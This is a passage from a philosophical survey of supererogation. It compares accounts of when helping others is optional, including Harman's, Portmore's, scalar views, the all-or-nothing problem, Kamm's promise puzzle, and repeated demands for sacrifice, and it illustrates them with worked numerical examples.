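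Harman can also explain how someone can knowingly go beyond duty. She argues that a person can think her reasons as a whole settle what she should do without thinking that morality demands it. So someone who thinks a great sacrifice is the thing to do need not think it is required. The soldier could have thought "I have to do this," meaning that his reasons as a whole settled the matter, without being confused about his duties.

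The deciding reason can be something other than doing good, such as a promise. Cara has promised to collect Sam, a nervous flier, from the airport, but her car breaks down, and having it ready in time will cost an extra $100. Harman thinks the unexpected expense might release Cara from her duty to go, but that she might still be right to conclude that she should go because she promised.

If half the food bank's volunteers have flu and the choir is only running through old favourites, Olivia probably ought to volunteer. If the choir has a concert on Sunday and she hasn't learned her part, she probably ought to sing. If she rehearses in the week of the flu, the other volunteers could truthfully say that she should have come, but they could not justifiably resent her for it. Harman thinks that Olivia would be open to moral criticism for not responding properly to her moral reasons, but not to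 blame. Philosophers have said little about this sort of criticism. In a 2023 abstract reproduced in PhilArchive's *Citations of Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Julius Schönherr complained that they have concentrated on blame, and he proposed an account of moral disappointment.

Portmore's work poses a serious challenge to Harman. He thinks that if you don't do what you have most moral reason to do, you can justify yourself only if you had at least as much reason overall to do something else. Suppose Olivia has most reason, all things considered, to volunteer. Then she can't justify going to choir practice, and it starts to look wrong after all. But Harman can draw a reply from Portmore's own example. He says that he ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day but is obliged only to send a card, because nobody could rightfully demand the flowers. Harman can say the same of Amanda's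 comments, since the student needs them badly but has no standing to demand a third set.

A bigger limitation is that Harman stipulates her verdicts as part of her stories. She claims only that each story could be true, not that anyone who heard about the draft, the toddler and the scholarship would have to agree about what Amanda should do. She therefore doesn't say how much optional good should count, or how to work it out. She does establish that "I don't have to" doesn't settle what to do, and that it makes sense for Olivia to go on deliberating.

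### When self-interest wins

Michael Slote and, in his early work, Portmore interpreted the choice in almost the opposite way. They thought Olivia is permitted to stay away from the food bank because she has more reason overall to sing. Portmore (2003), in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation*, argued that people have a moral option whenever looking after their own interests is morally worse but better all things considered from their own position.

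This means ranking the same two outcomes twice. Suppose the moral ranking counts only the good of other people, so the food bank scores 9 and the choir scores 0. Suppose the overall ranking also includes Olivia's own good, counted double, so the food bank still scores 9 but the choir now scores 10. Rehearsing is permissible because it is better overall, although volunteering would be admirable because it is morally better.

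Kagan's question to Nagel applies here too: why don't Olivia's own interests create a duty to rehearse? Portmore answers that they aren't moral reasons. If he would enjoy a Coke and doesn't drink it, he may be foolish, but he isn't immoral. If he does drink it, he doesn't go beyond duty. On this view, a person's own interests, like permitting reasons, create no moral requirement.

But they seem to create a rational requirement. Kagan raised this objection to Slote in 1991. If Olivia has more reason overall to sing, it would be irrational for her to volunteer, and the same argument would make the soldier irrational for falling on the grenade. Postow made a similar objection in 2005, arguing that many supererogatory acts are not irrational and that a moral theory that encourages irrational acts is defective. Some supererogatory acts are mistakes, as Betsy's would be if she stayed to hear the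 song, but it is hard to believe that they all are.

Dale Dorsey's version is more careful. He describes supererogatory acts as morally good ones for which "one does not have decisive practical reason". A reason can be good enough to act on without being decisive, so on Dorsey's view a soldier who falls on the grenade needn't be irrational. But if the reasons for falling on it are never decisive, nobody makes Amanda's kind of mistake, and Harman gives good grounds for thinking that people do.

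Portmore now replies to Kagan that the two sets of reasons may be equal. Olivia would then have enough reason to volunteer and enough reason to rehearse, and both would be rational. He also argues that her permission to rehearse should depend on her reasons overall. He thinks that calling an act wrong means a person would deserve blame for doing it without an excuse. People are open to blame only because they can recognise reasons and respond to them. It would therefore be unjust to blame Olivia for a choice she could reach by using this ability perfectly. So if she has enough reason to rehearse, rehearsing can't be wrong.

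The trouble with this reply is that ties ought to be very rare. With Olivia's figures, the choir and the food bank tie only if her own good counts for exactly 1.8 times as much as other people's. She would have to go to the food bank if one more family turned up there, or sing if her favourite piece were on the programme. Kagan made this point too, and the cookie example raises the same problem. Portmore answers that the problem isn't special to him, because anyone who accepts Raz's basic belief has to explain why people so often have a free choice. That is fair, but the problem still needs solving.

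### Judging a life instead of a Saturday

Portmore's solution, which he developed in books published in 2011 and 2019, is to compare whole courses of life instead of single acts. An act is then reasonable if it belongs to one of the courses the person has most reason to follow.

Portmore uses the example of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of them have recommended working on Wall Street, living on about $35,000 a year and giving away the rest. Someone who did this in New York would share a cramped flat and probably couldn't afford children, music lessons or holidays. She might spend her time off recovering from donating a kidney, since the risk of dying from the operation is only about 1 in 4,000. Portmore is willing to assume that this is the morally best life. He doubts that people have most reason to lead it, because they also have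 good reason to raise families, travel and do work they find fulfilling. He thinks they should aim for a reasonable balance between these things and helping others.

Suppose a reasonable balance for Olivia includes between 10 and 15 Saturdays a year at the food bank. She can volunteer this week and sing next week, or sing this week and volunteer next week. Both plans strike a reasonable balance, so she has as much reason to follow one as the other and may do either today. Portmore can therefore say that the reasons for volunteering and singing today are equal, even though a day at the food bank does more good, because the equality comes from the plans. If she puts off volunteering until only ten Saturdays are left in the year, she no longer has a choice, because every balanced plan now has her at the food bank each week.

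Of all these views, this one comes closest to giving Olivia a quantity. The quantity is useful because it is easier to decide roughly how much of a year should go to other people than to weigh one rehearsal against one shift. The view also explains how somebody who always chooses the choir could be making a mistake, even if no single Saturday is the mistake. But it depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable", and nothing in its structure shows that the right range is 10 to 15 Saturdays rather than 2 to 5 or 40 to 45.

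The cookie example raises the same problem for plans. If Olivia has slightly more reason to volunteer this week than next, a plan in which she volunteers this week is slightly better than one in which she volunteers next week. Portmore could say that any balanced plan is good enough and that small improvements don't matter, but then he would no longer be relying on exact equality. Gert has also raised worries about the solution.

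Portmore's idea of balance fits heroic sacrifice less well than it fits everyday choices about how to spend a Saturday. Olivia can sing now and volunteer later, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade has no later time in which to restore the balance. Portmore would have to say that a life cut short by saving several others can be as reasonable as a longer one with more of everything in it. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the idea of balance. This matters because the soldier's case was supposed to be the clearest example of going beyond duty.

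### Better and worse without a line

All the views so far assume that duty stops somewhere. Alastair Norcross argues that consequentialists should drop this assumption and speak only of better and worse acts, which makes morality scalar, like height. If Olivia had a duty to help on ten Saturdays a year, missing the tenth would be wrong and missing the eleventh would not, even though helping on either day might do the same good. Norcross thinks nothing about the acts themselves could justify treating them so differently.

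On a scalar view, Olivia's volunteering at the food bank does 9 units of good and her choir does 5, so volunteering is better by 4. That difference is the most exact quantity available, and it requires no theory of where duty ends. Heroism isn't a puzzle on this view either, because dying to save five people is much better than not saving them, and nobody has to decide whether it was a duty.

Critics object that morality rules some acts out as well as ranking them. On a scalar view, letting the child drown in Singer's pond is worse than wading in, just as rehearsing is worse than volunteering, and the word "wrong" no longer marks the difference. Norcross can reply that letting the child drown is far worse and that wading in is easy, which is what a person needs to know to choose well. People can still have reasons to blame someone who leaves a child to drown, because blame may do good. The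 ranking seems enough to guide the choice, though many people will feel that the child's parents are owed more than being told that the bystander's act ranked very low.

The greater difficulty for Olivia is that the 4 units are based on her singing being worth exactly what anyone else's would be. Scheffler argued that people reasonably care more than that about their own projects. A ranking that ignores this is exact but incomplete, and if the ranking gives her projects extra weight, someone has to specify how much. Removing the line between duty and optional good therefore leaves the problem that the multiplier was meant to solve.

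Richard Chappell defends a more relaxed position, which he calls beneficentrism. He thinks promoting the general welfare is very important and should be one of the central projects of a person's life. He also allows people to favour their own children and friends. He has little interest in whether a given amount of help is a duty, because good people want to act well, not just avoid doing wrong. When someone asked whether half an hour of volunteering a week would count as a central project, he said the idea was deliberately vague and that more is better.

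One of Chappell's examples suits Olivia. Somebody could press a button to save a drowning stranger, but lifts her finger off it because saving strangers does nothing for music, her chosen cause. Chappell thinks this would be indecent. If a second button supported the arts, and she could press only one, he accepts that some people would let her choose the arts, though not if the first button prevented a genocide. So a commitment to music can carry limited weight, but it never makes other people's interests count for nothing.

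The philosopher Amod Lele thinks Chappell asks for too much, and in the wrong way. Lele had argued in *The superogatory acts are the ones that matter* (2015) that obligation should have a "significant but small role" in how we think about a good life. He thinks we have a duty to promote the welfare of people we deal with directly, such as family, friends, co-workers and perhaps neighbours. We must avoid causing certain harms to everyone else, but helping them is optional. Olivia might therefore owe help to Mary or the other altos, but not to the strangers who use the food bank.

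Lele wants a firm line because people need to be able to say they have done enough. Charities send emails every day asking for more, and employers expect work at weekends. Giving in to one request rarely reduces the next, and women face more pressure than men to give in. A person who has met her obligations can keep a clear conscience and get on with her life. Lele argues that if Chappell calls such a person lax, he doesn't really believe that what she did was permissible.

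He is right that guilt is a bad guide, and a scalar view may encourage it, since there is always something better that Olivia could have done. But his argument about laxity overlooks Harman's category. Chappell could say that Olivia makes a moral mistake if she never thinks about strangers, but still does nothing wrong. Lele would compare this mistake to riding a motorbike without a helmet. That comparison ignores the strangers' interests, since the rider is risking her own life.

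He accepts that a person might devote to the general welfare a tenth or more of what is left after she meets her obligations, but he thinks the proportion should depend on her own flourishing and on what she cares about. This would be a sensible way for Olivia to choose between the choir and a pottery class, but it seems the wrong way to decide how much the food bank matters. The reason to go to the food bank is that people there need food, whether or not handing it out would make her life go better.

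### Doubt about where duty ends

Olivia may also suspect that she has drawn the line in the wrong place. Most people who think about these questions disagree with one another, and Singer might be right. Suppose she is 90% confident that she may rehearse and 10% confident that volunteering is a duty. It may seem that she should play safe and volunteer, since volunteering is not wrong on either view and rehearsing carries a 10% risk of doing wrong.

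As a rough illustration of how this could matter, suppose her own good counts double, so the choir beats the food bank by 10 to 9, and doing wrong would be as bad as losing 20 units. A 10% chance that choosing the choir is wrong is then equivalent to losing 2 units. Adding 2 to the food bank's score brings it to 11, so she should now volunteer.

The same argument applies next Saturday, and when Olivia considers giving away another $200 or one of her kidneys, because she can't rule out Singer's strong principle then either. Where lives are at stake, failing in a duty would be a very serious wrong, so even a small chance of it would carry a lot of weight. Someone who reasoned like this could be nearly certain that she was free to keep most of what she had, and hardly ever get to use that freedom. A defender of the argument can reply that a large enough sacrifice would still outweigh a small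 risk of wrongdoing, but she would first need to decide how bad the wrong would be, and the views she is comparing differ on this.

Harman (2015) rejects this way of thinking in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*. She considers someone who believes that an act is required, and that not doing it would be a minor wrong, but who also thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. Harman sets out the case for avoiding even that risk, then argues that if the act is in fact required, the person should do it despite her doubts. Otherwise, Harman says, a sincere but false moral belief would excuse people who did terrible things. On this view, if Olivia really is free to rehearse, her doubts give her no extra reason to volunteer, and if she really has a duty to volunteer, being 90% sure that she doesn't won't excuse her.

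The point about excuses is strong, but it concerns blame, and Olivia is trying to make a decision. Telling her to do whatever morality in fact requires is little help when she doesn't know what that is. It seems reasonable for her to be more careful when she might be doing something seriously wrong, even if care can't guarantee that she acts rightly and carelessness about morality wouldn't excuse her.

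There are still two reasons not to give the doubt much weight of its own. One is that it can count in favor of either choice. Portmore thinks it would have been wrong for Mozart to waste his gifts by becoming a mason, even if he had been just as happy. If Olivia has an exceptional voice, she might have to allow for a small chance that she has a duty to sing.

The other is the risk of double counting. Volunteering might be a duty because people are short of food and she could easily help, but those facts were already reasons to go when she thought going was optional. If thinking about them makes her less sure that she is permitted to stay away, she should first check whether she originally gave them enough weight.

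## Two puzzles about the weight of optional help

So far Olivia has mostly had to choose between helping somebody and doing something for herself. Real choices often include a third option, such as a better way of helping or a promise to keep. Philosophers have found two cases of this kind in which judgments that each seem obvious are hard to reconcile.

### Saving one child when you could save two

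In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), Joe Horton describes a building that is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can let it crush your arms and save either one child or both. Most people think you may refuse, because losing both arms is an enormous sacrifice. But if you accept the loss, it seems wrong to save only one child, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice.

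Suppose you dislike one of the children. You are willing to lose your arms for the other child, but you are not going to save both. Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), goes through Horton's reasoning about this case, which comes down to four claims that can't all be true:

1. You may save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
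4. It is not the case that you ought to save neither child rather than save one.

The first three claims together imply that someone who won't save both children should let both die. Hardly anybody can accept that, so we have to reject one of the three.

Horton thinks you may save neither child unless you are willing to lose your arms to save one. If you are willing, you have a duty to save both, and if you won't do that, you should do the next best thing and save one. He argues that we must be able to justify our acts to the people they affect. You can't tell the second child that you left her to die because of your arms if you were willing to lose them anyway.

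Horton recognises that his view has an awkward consequence. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so his view implies that they had a duty to make it. The soldier who fell on the grenade would only have done his duty. We could still admire his willingness, but we could no longer call his act optional. Pummer adds a case in which two people both keep their arms and let the children die. Until the end, one was willing to make the sacrifice but also willing not to, while the other was entirely unwilling to make it. Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly, but being mean presumably doesn't reduce what a person is morally required to do. Archer made much the same objection to excusing No Help Nigel.

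McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks the duty arises because you have already taken on the risk or harm. He uses an example of Kagan's in which you run into a burning building, find a child and a caged bird, and can carry only one out. You take the bird. Kagan thinks this is wrong even if you had no duty to go in, and McMahan thinks it is wrong because, once inside, you can save the child at no further risk. The same explanation works for Horton's case if you save the children one after the other. Saving the first child is optional, but once you have lost your arms doing so, you must save the second.

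It doesn't work if you have to choose between saving one and saving both in a single act. McMahan imagines a racist who could, at great sacrifice to himself, save either a white person or both that person and a black person. He is willing to do only the first. McMahan can't believe that morality requires letting the white person die because the rescuer is racist. He suggests that saving only the white person is wrong but not impermissible, though he isn't confident that this makes sense. By "wrong" he means that the racist ought to do something else, and by "not impermissible" that saving one person is better than another option the racist is allowed to choose. We can say both without inventing a category between the permissible and the impermissible.

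### What to do if you won't do the best thing

Pummer rejects the third claim, that you ought to choose a permissible option over a wrong one. The claim does work in many cases. For example, if you may say something nice or say nothing, but it would be wrong to say something nasty, then you ought to say nothing if you won't say something nice. But suppose that pressing a button would save a hundred children and drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You may press neither. Pressing the first button is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. The third claim then implies that if you won't press the second button, you must let a hundred children die, which is absurd.

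Pummer's alternative relies on conditional obligations, which concern what you ought to do given that you are not going to do something else. The standard example is that if you are going to murder someone, you ought to do it gently, but it doesn't follow that you ought to commit a gentle murder. Pummer thinks there are conditional permissions too. If you are not going to save both children, you may save one or neither. Saving one remains wrong, because you could have saved both, but this no longer implies that you should let both die instead.

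This requires a wrong act to be better than a permissible one. Muñoz shows how that can happen by giving each option one weight for the reasons in its favour and another for any prerogative.

| Option | Reasons | Prerogative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save neither | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

An option is permissible if its two weights add up to at least as much as the reasons for each alternative. Saving neither totals 11, more than the 10 for saving both, so it is permissible. Saving one totals only 5, so it is wrong. You can't appeal to your arms to justify it, since you would lose them whether you saved one child or both. But there is more reason to save one child than to save neither, because 5 is more than 1.

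Muñoz and Pummer turn this into a general rule in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*. You cross out the options you have decided against and compare the rest in the same way. Once saving both is crossed out, saving one is permissible because no remaining option has stronger reasons in its favor, and saving neither is permissible because 11 is more than 5. A simpler rule of doing the next best thing would require you to lose your arms for one child. That would be too much to require, since you wouldn't have had to do it if only one child had been in the building.

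Under the rule, an option you have ruled out doesn't count when you judge whether something better is available, but it still counts when it affects what your other choices express. Ruling out an option is therefore different from imagining that it was never available. If you could wear a costume to a costume party, it may be rude to turn up in ordinary clothes, and deciding not to dress up doesn't make it less rude.

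Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to Horton and Pummer's approach to such cases. He thinks they presume that people should do as much good as possible and allow exceptions mainly because of what the agent would have to sacrifice. He calls this "half-hearted non-consequentialism" and defends a view that drops the presumption. Dropping it matters more for charity than for the collapsing building, where Muñoz takes Sinclair to agree with Horton. Without the presumption, we need a separate argument that a donor who chooses a less effective charity does anything wrong. In a later article, *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair also doubts that Pummer's framework of requiring and permitting reasons is as uncontroversial as Pummer hopes.

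Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, finds none of the proposed solutions fully satisfactory. The solution that Muñoz and Pummer share has the uncomfortable implication that a person who loses her arms saving one of two children has acted wrongly, while a bystander who did nothing has not. But they can add that she did far better than he did, and that if she was never going to save both, she was right not to stand by as he did. That seems easier to accept than telling her to let both children die or denying that she was free to save neither.

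### Gifts that do too little for their size

In *Beyond the Call of Duty*, Wessels (2015) describes a similar problem about donations. Her figures are invented, and she invites readers to change any costs or benefits they think are unrealistic.

| Donation | Lives saved |
| --- | --- |
| €0 | 0 |
| €50 | 1 |
| €5,000 | 100 |
| €10,000 | 101 |
| €10,050 | 200 |

Suppose duty requires you to give €50, so giving €5,000 is supererogatory. Giving €10,000 would save one more life than giving €5,000, but Wessels thinks it would be wrong, because giving €10,050 would save 99 more people and you would hardly notice the extra €50. She calls this a supererogation hole, a gift that is not permissible even though a smaller one and a larger one both go beyond duty. A theory that counts any act as supererogatory once it does more than a certain amount of good can't allow for such holes, which is another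 problem for satisficing.

The rule for conditional permissions helps here too. Someone who has firmly decided not to give more than €10,000 may still give €10,000. She needn't cut her gift to €5,000 to avoid doing wrong, and the larger gift would save one more person.

Wessels then supposes that every further €50 above €10,050 saves another 100 people. If you have to add €50 at €10,000, it seems you also have to add it at €10,050, at €10,100 and so on, until you have given €50,000. You could have stopped at €5,000, but by going as far as €10,000 you would take on a duty to give €50,000.

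One response is to set a fixed limit on how much anyone must give up. Wessels rejects this because, however much a person has sacrificed, we can imagine a benefit so large that she ought to bear a little more. Wessels instead proposes a "bulk discount": the more of a burden you already bear, the less you have to add for the same benefit. If you have already given €11,000, you might have to add only €25. She accepts that the demands could still add up to more than any limit, only more slowly. This is a weakness, because the discount was meant to explain how a generous person could stop giving. It would do so only if it grew fast enough to outweigh the benefit of the next gift, and her proposal does not determine how fast it should grow.

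### Giving to a weaker cause that you love

A donor who adds €50 in Wessels's example helps more people at almost no cost to herself. Choosing between charities is usually different, because the more effective charity would help different people. Pummer doesn't think this makes it permissible to give to the less effective one. He imagines that by sacrificing your arms, you could save either one child or five others. He argues that saving the one would be wrong, even though that child would die if you saved the five. He and Horton think the same often applies to charity, and Pummer would find it incredible if it were permissible to waste money in this way but not arms.

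McMahan is sympathetic to effective altruism but doubts the argument extends to most donors. His main example is the American hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who left an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion, most of it to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan thinks most of this money was not morally hers and should arguably have gone wherever it would do the most good. But he thinks some of it was hers to keep or even burn, and he asks whether she could permissibly give that part to dogs when it would have done more good for people.

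McMahan thinks the donor could permissibly give her money to help dogs rather than people, or at least that the rescue cases don't show otherwise. Giving it to people would have been worse for the dogs and an extra sacrifice for her, because she cared about dogs. She also chose the cause before giving up anything. To show why that matters, McMahan changes Kagan's fire so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, with time to use only one. A bird lover who runs in for the bird is never in a position to save the child at no further risk. McMahan finds it counterintuitive that she may leave the child, but he can't explain why it would be wrong to save the bird if she was free to stay outside. Donors are usually in the same position as the bird lover, since they choose a charity before they pay.

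McMahan's view puts too much weight on timing. Suppose Olivia pays $200 into a charitable fund that can't return it, and chooses who gets it a month later. By then she has already given up the money, so on McMahan's view she must choose the charity that does the most good. If she had sent the money straight to a charity, she would have had no such duty. It is hard to see why people facing starvation should have a stronger claim on her because she used the fund.

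What the donor would lose by switching seems more important. Suppose Olivia's mother died of a rare disease, and Olivia wants to give $200 to research on it, which would do 10 units of good. Famine relief would do 50. Either gift would leave her $200 poorer, but supporting the research means so much to her that it would leave her half a unit better off than giving to famine relief. Switching would therefore do 40 more units of good for others, but she would lose half a unit. If the multiplier is 100, she may refuse to switch, because her loss counts as 50 units, which is more than 40. If her attachment were worth only a tenth of a unit, her loss would count as 10, and giving to the research would be wrong, even though she could permissibly keep the money.

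If she still wasn't going to give to famine relief, giving the $200 to the research would be better than keeping it. So a friend who knows of a more effective charity has good reason to tell her about it, but no reason to talk her out of giving.

Some attachments don't justify withholding help. The racist in McMahan's example finds it repugnant to save a black person, but that doesn't justify leaving one to die. McMahan also doesn't think a love of birds would justify leaving a child once you were inside the building. Horton makes an exception for donors who have an adequate personal reason to prefer the less effective cause. Grief for a parent seems to be an adequate reason when the other charity would do only modestly more good, but not when it would save hundreds of lives.

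Berkey (2020) argues in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* that few donors have a conditional duty to choose the more effective charity. If he is right, effective altruists can't avoid the older dispute about how much people have to give. McMahan similarly suggests that effective altruists might do better to argue that much less giving is optional than people suppose.

### An optional rescue and a promise

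Frances Kamm published the other puzzle in 1985. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find that you could save a stranger's life at great personal cost. In her version the cost is a kidney, and in Muñoz's it is your arms. Three judgments seem right:

- You may do nothing rather than carry out the rescue, because the cost is so high.
- You may carry out the rescue rather than keep your promise, because a life matters more than lunch.
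- You may not do nothing rather than keep your promise.

We can't explain these judgments by giving each consideration a single weight. Suppose the promise has a weight of 5. The rescue must weigh at least 5 to justify breaking the promise, so say it weighs 8. Your own interest must then weigh at least 8 to justify refusing the rescue. But 8 is more than 5, so your interest would also justify breaking the promise to sit at home. Other figures give the same result, because if your interest is at least as strong as the rescue, and the rescue is at least as strong as the promise, then your interest must be at least as strong as the promise.

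Kamm's own answer measures a consideration both by how much effort it can require of you and by what it can take precedence over, since the two may differ. A promise can require more effort than an optional rescue, while the rescue can take precedence over more things. Muñoz objects that this gives the wrong result when we add the chance to save a second person for the same sacrifice. If saving one person has more justification than keeping the promise, anything that makes saving only one wrong should also make keeping the promise wrong. But the chance to save two makes it wrong to save only one, and you may still keep your promise to go to lunch. Archer adds a third measure, for how strongly morality favours an act, and Muñoz thinks Archer's view has the same problem.

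In Muñoz's solution, the weight of your prerogative to do nothing depends on how much more the alternative would harm you. The prerogative is strong when the alternative is the rescue, which would cost you your arms, and absent when the alternative is keeping your promise to have lunch, which wouldn't. With invented figures, suppose the reasons have weights of 1 for doing nothing, 5 for keeping the promise and 10 for the rescue, and the prerogative to avoid losing your arms has a weight of 10.

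| Choice | Reasons plus prerogative | Reasons for the alternative | Permissible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing rather than rescue | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 | Yes |
| Rescue rather than keep the promise | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Keep the promise rather than rescue | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Do nothing rather than keep the promise | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 | No |

When all three options are open, you may go to lunch or save the stranger, but you may not stay at home. The reasons for the rescue are the strongest, and they override your duty to your friend, yet you may still refuse it. Similarly, in Horton's case, it is wrong to save only one child because you could save both, although you don't have to save both. In each case, an optional good act changes which other options are permissible.

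Kamm's puzzle doesn't always depend on your having much more to lose from the rescue than from lunch, as a case that Muñoz adapts from Dale Dorsey shows. You could beat up a stranger called Roy and take his money, then either buy yourself a car or give the money to an organisation that would save ten lives. Dorsey thinks you may beat Roy up to save the ten, and needn't give up the car for them, but may not beat him up to get the car. You would lose the same car by helping the ten as by respecting Roy's rights. Muñoz relies on the view that people have no prerogative to violate rights for their own benefit, so wanting a car can count against helping strangers but not against respecting Roy's rights. Many people will reject Dorsey's judgments, since it is doubtful that you may assault somebody to raise money for charity, or that a car is worth more to you than ten lives. But anyone who accepts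 them can't explain them just by comparing what you stand to lose.

Kamm's puzzle can come up in less dramatic choices. Suppose Olivia has promised to take Mary to Saturday's game. Then a river floods a nearby town, and the town asks for volunteers to spend an exhausting weekend filling sandbags. Olivia may break her promise and go help, or she may decide that the work is too much for her and take Mary to the game. But she can't spend the weekend sewing on the grounds that filling sandbags is too exhausting and the flood matters more than the game.

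Pummer's 2019 account implies that if Olivia has already decided to let Mary down, she has to fill sandbags. Nothing else would excuse breaking her promise, so filling sandbags is the only permissible option left, and it is also the best. Kamm doubted this, writing that missing a lunch date would not necessarily leave her with a duty to give up a kidney. Muñoz and Pummer now agree with Kamm, and their rule explains why Olivia has no duty to fill sandbags. Once the game is ruled out, she only has to compare sewing with filling sandbags, and the hard work still justifies refusing to fill them. If she stays at home, she wrongs Mary by breaking her promise, but she doesn't fail in a duty to the people in the flooded town.

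## Whether past sacrifices reduce what is asked of you now

Suppose Olivia fills sandbags after all, and the river floods again the next weekend and the one after. Each time, the town needs her as much as before, and helping would take one more of her weekends. Even someone who thinks she had to go the first time may doubt that she has to go the fiftieth.

Readers imagine Singer's case of the child in the pond happening once, which makes this problem easy to miss. Singer's later book *The Life You Can Save* (2009) describes someone who has just sent $200 to an agency that can save a child's life for that amount. Singer tells the donor not to celebrate with champagne or a film, because the money those would cost, with a few other savings, would save another child.

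### A pond every day

Several philosophers, including Fiona Woollard, have replied by adding more ponds. You pass one drowning child after another, and each rescue makes you drop what you were doing, until you have no time left for yourself. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, gives a detailed version. Unlucky Lisa's bank calls to say that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes, and will continue until she comes in to stop them. The bank won't refund her. It is across the street from her work, but on the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Each rescue takes five minutes, so it costs her $200. Every child still in the water when she goes into the bank will die. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

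Singer's strong principle requires Lisa to go on rescuing children until she has lost her house, car and books and has only what she needs to live healthily. She may never rebuild her life, because more children are drowning in the ponds every morning. Timmerman thinks morality would let her stop the hackers early at least once in the next 80 years so that she could go to the theatre. One such exception is enough to make the principle false. He is inclined to think that Lisa has to rescue a great many children, though far fewer than the principle requires, and he doesn't suggest a number.

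If Lisa has $200 a day left after paying for necessities, she can save one child a day, or 29,200 over 80 years. If she spends one day's $200 on an evening at the theatre, she saves 29,199. That evening means not saving a child she could have saved, though it seems a very small thing to allow her when we look only at the totals.

Timmerman accepts that a committed consequentialist won't be persuaded. Singer also distrusts intuitions about particular cases, so he could dismiss this one. Timmerman replies that Singer used the single pond to show readers what they already believed, and that the daily ponds serve the same purpose. If we can't trust judgments about Lisa, we can't trust judgments about the single pond either. This is a good reply to Singer's argument from the pond, but it doesn't show that his conclusion is false. *Save (some of) the Children* (Timmerman 2018) defends the case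 again and traces one of the criticisms to a common misunderstanding of Singer's essay.

### Why a fixed multiplier sets no limit

A prerogative that lets Lisa multiply her own losses by a fixed amount when weighing them against other people's doesn't limit how much she can be required to give up over a series of requests. Suppose the multiplier, M, is 10, and Olivia gets a hundred requests. By meeting each one, she would lose 1 unit and others would gain 12. She has to meet the first, because 12 is more than 10 × 1, and the same calculation applies to the other ninety-nine. Adding them up before deciding makes no difference, because she would lose 100 units in total and others would gain 1,200, which is more than 10 × 100.

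A view can therefore be moderate in principle and extreme in practice. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, takes this distinction from Brian Berkey, who separates the claim that we may give our own interests extra weight from the claim that morality requires about as much of us as most people think. Someone who sets M at 10 gives her own interests extra weight, but she may still have to give away most of what she has because so many people are in need.

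Raising M causes other problems. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) imagines that learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight, and that the lessons would cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money could treat 2,500 people. To be free to take the lessons, he would need an M of 10,000. But then, roughly speaking, he could also refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a small fire about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car. Noggle credits the general dilemma to James Fishkin. A principle strong enough to require you to save one life at a small sacrifice becomes overwhelming when millions of people need saving, but if it is weakened enough to avoid this, it hardly ever requires you to help anybody.

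A multiplier that rises with the size of the sacrifice can deal with the guitar and the car, because losing a lifelong dream is much worse than losing a dollar. It doesn't help with a series of small requests, so a charity could get around Olivia's prerogative by asking for monthly payments. Suppose M is 5 for a sacrifice of 1 unit and 20 for a sacrifice of 100. If someone asks Olivia for 100 units at once to bring others 1,200, she may refuse, because 1,200 is less than 20 × 100. If they ask for one unit at a time, she has to give all 100, because each unit brings others 12, which is more than 5 × 1.

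### The thousand-and-first person

Garrett Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) distinguishes two ways of judging a series of requests for help. On an iterative approach, you consider only the sacrifice each request requires, as though it were the first. On an aggregative approach, you also count what you have already given up. Cullity argues that the iterative approach leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand, which requires you to keep contributing until there are no more lives to save or your share of saving one more life would by itself be too great a sacrifice. Giving up a film or a meal out is never that great a sacrifice, so you would have to give up nearly all of them.

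Cullity eventually rejects the Extreme Demand, but he first makes a strong case for it. A beneficent person helps somebody because that person needs help, and what she did for other people yesterday doesn't change his need. So whatever she had to give up for the first person, she also has to give up for "the thousand-and-first person". In a review that shares the book's title, *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard explains why Cullity distrusts the more comfortable view. It tempts us to ask how much we should do for everybody we could help, taken as a group, even though the thousand-and-first person got nothing out of the first thousand rescues.

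The thousand-and-first person is right about his need, but need is only one of the things we have to weigh. If the burden of helping gives you a permitting reason to refuse, past sacrifices can strengthen your permission without weakening the reason to help. You could then tell him that you have already given up so much that nobody can require this of you as well, without implying that he matters less than the people you helped before.

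He might answer that those sacrifices are over, and that letting him die won't bring any of them back. One reply is that past sacrifices often make the next one worse. Olivia would miss her last free evening of the week more than she would miss one of seven. The iterative approach can count this as part of what she would lose by helping today. The aggregative approach can also give a loss more weight because of earlier sacrifices, even when they don't make the loss itself any worse. The best argument for this is that people have a claim to a life with some room for their own concerns, and we can't tell whether Olivia has such a life by looking at one evening at a time. Each evening she gives up may be a small loss, even if she has had none to herself by the end of the year.

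If Olivia was free not to take Mary to the first baseball game, she doesn't need to cite the nine they have been to in order to refuse a tenth. If she had a duty to take Mary at all, the nine games may have fulfilled it. Either way, Mary would enjoy the tenth game as much as ever, so Olivia has as much reason to invite her as before. The nine games affect how good the invitation is compared with an evening's sewing only if they have changed something else, such as by putting the quilt two months behind.

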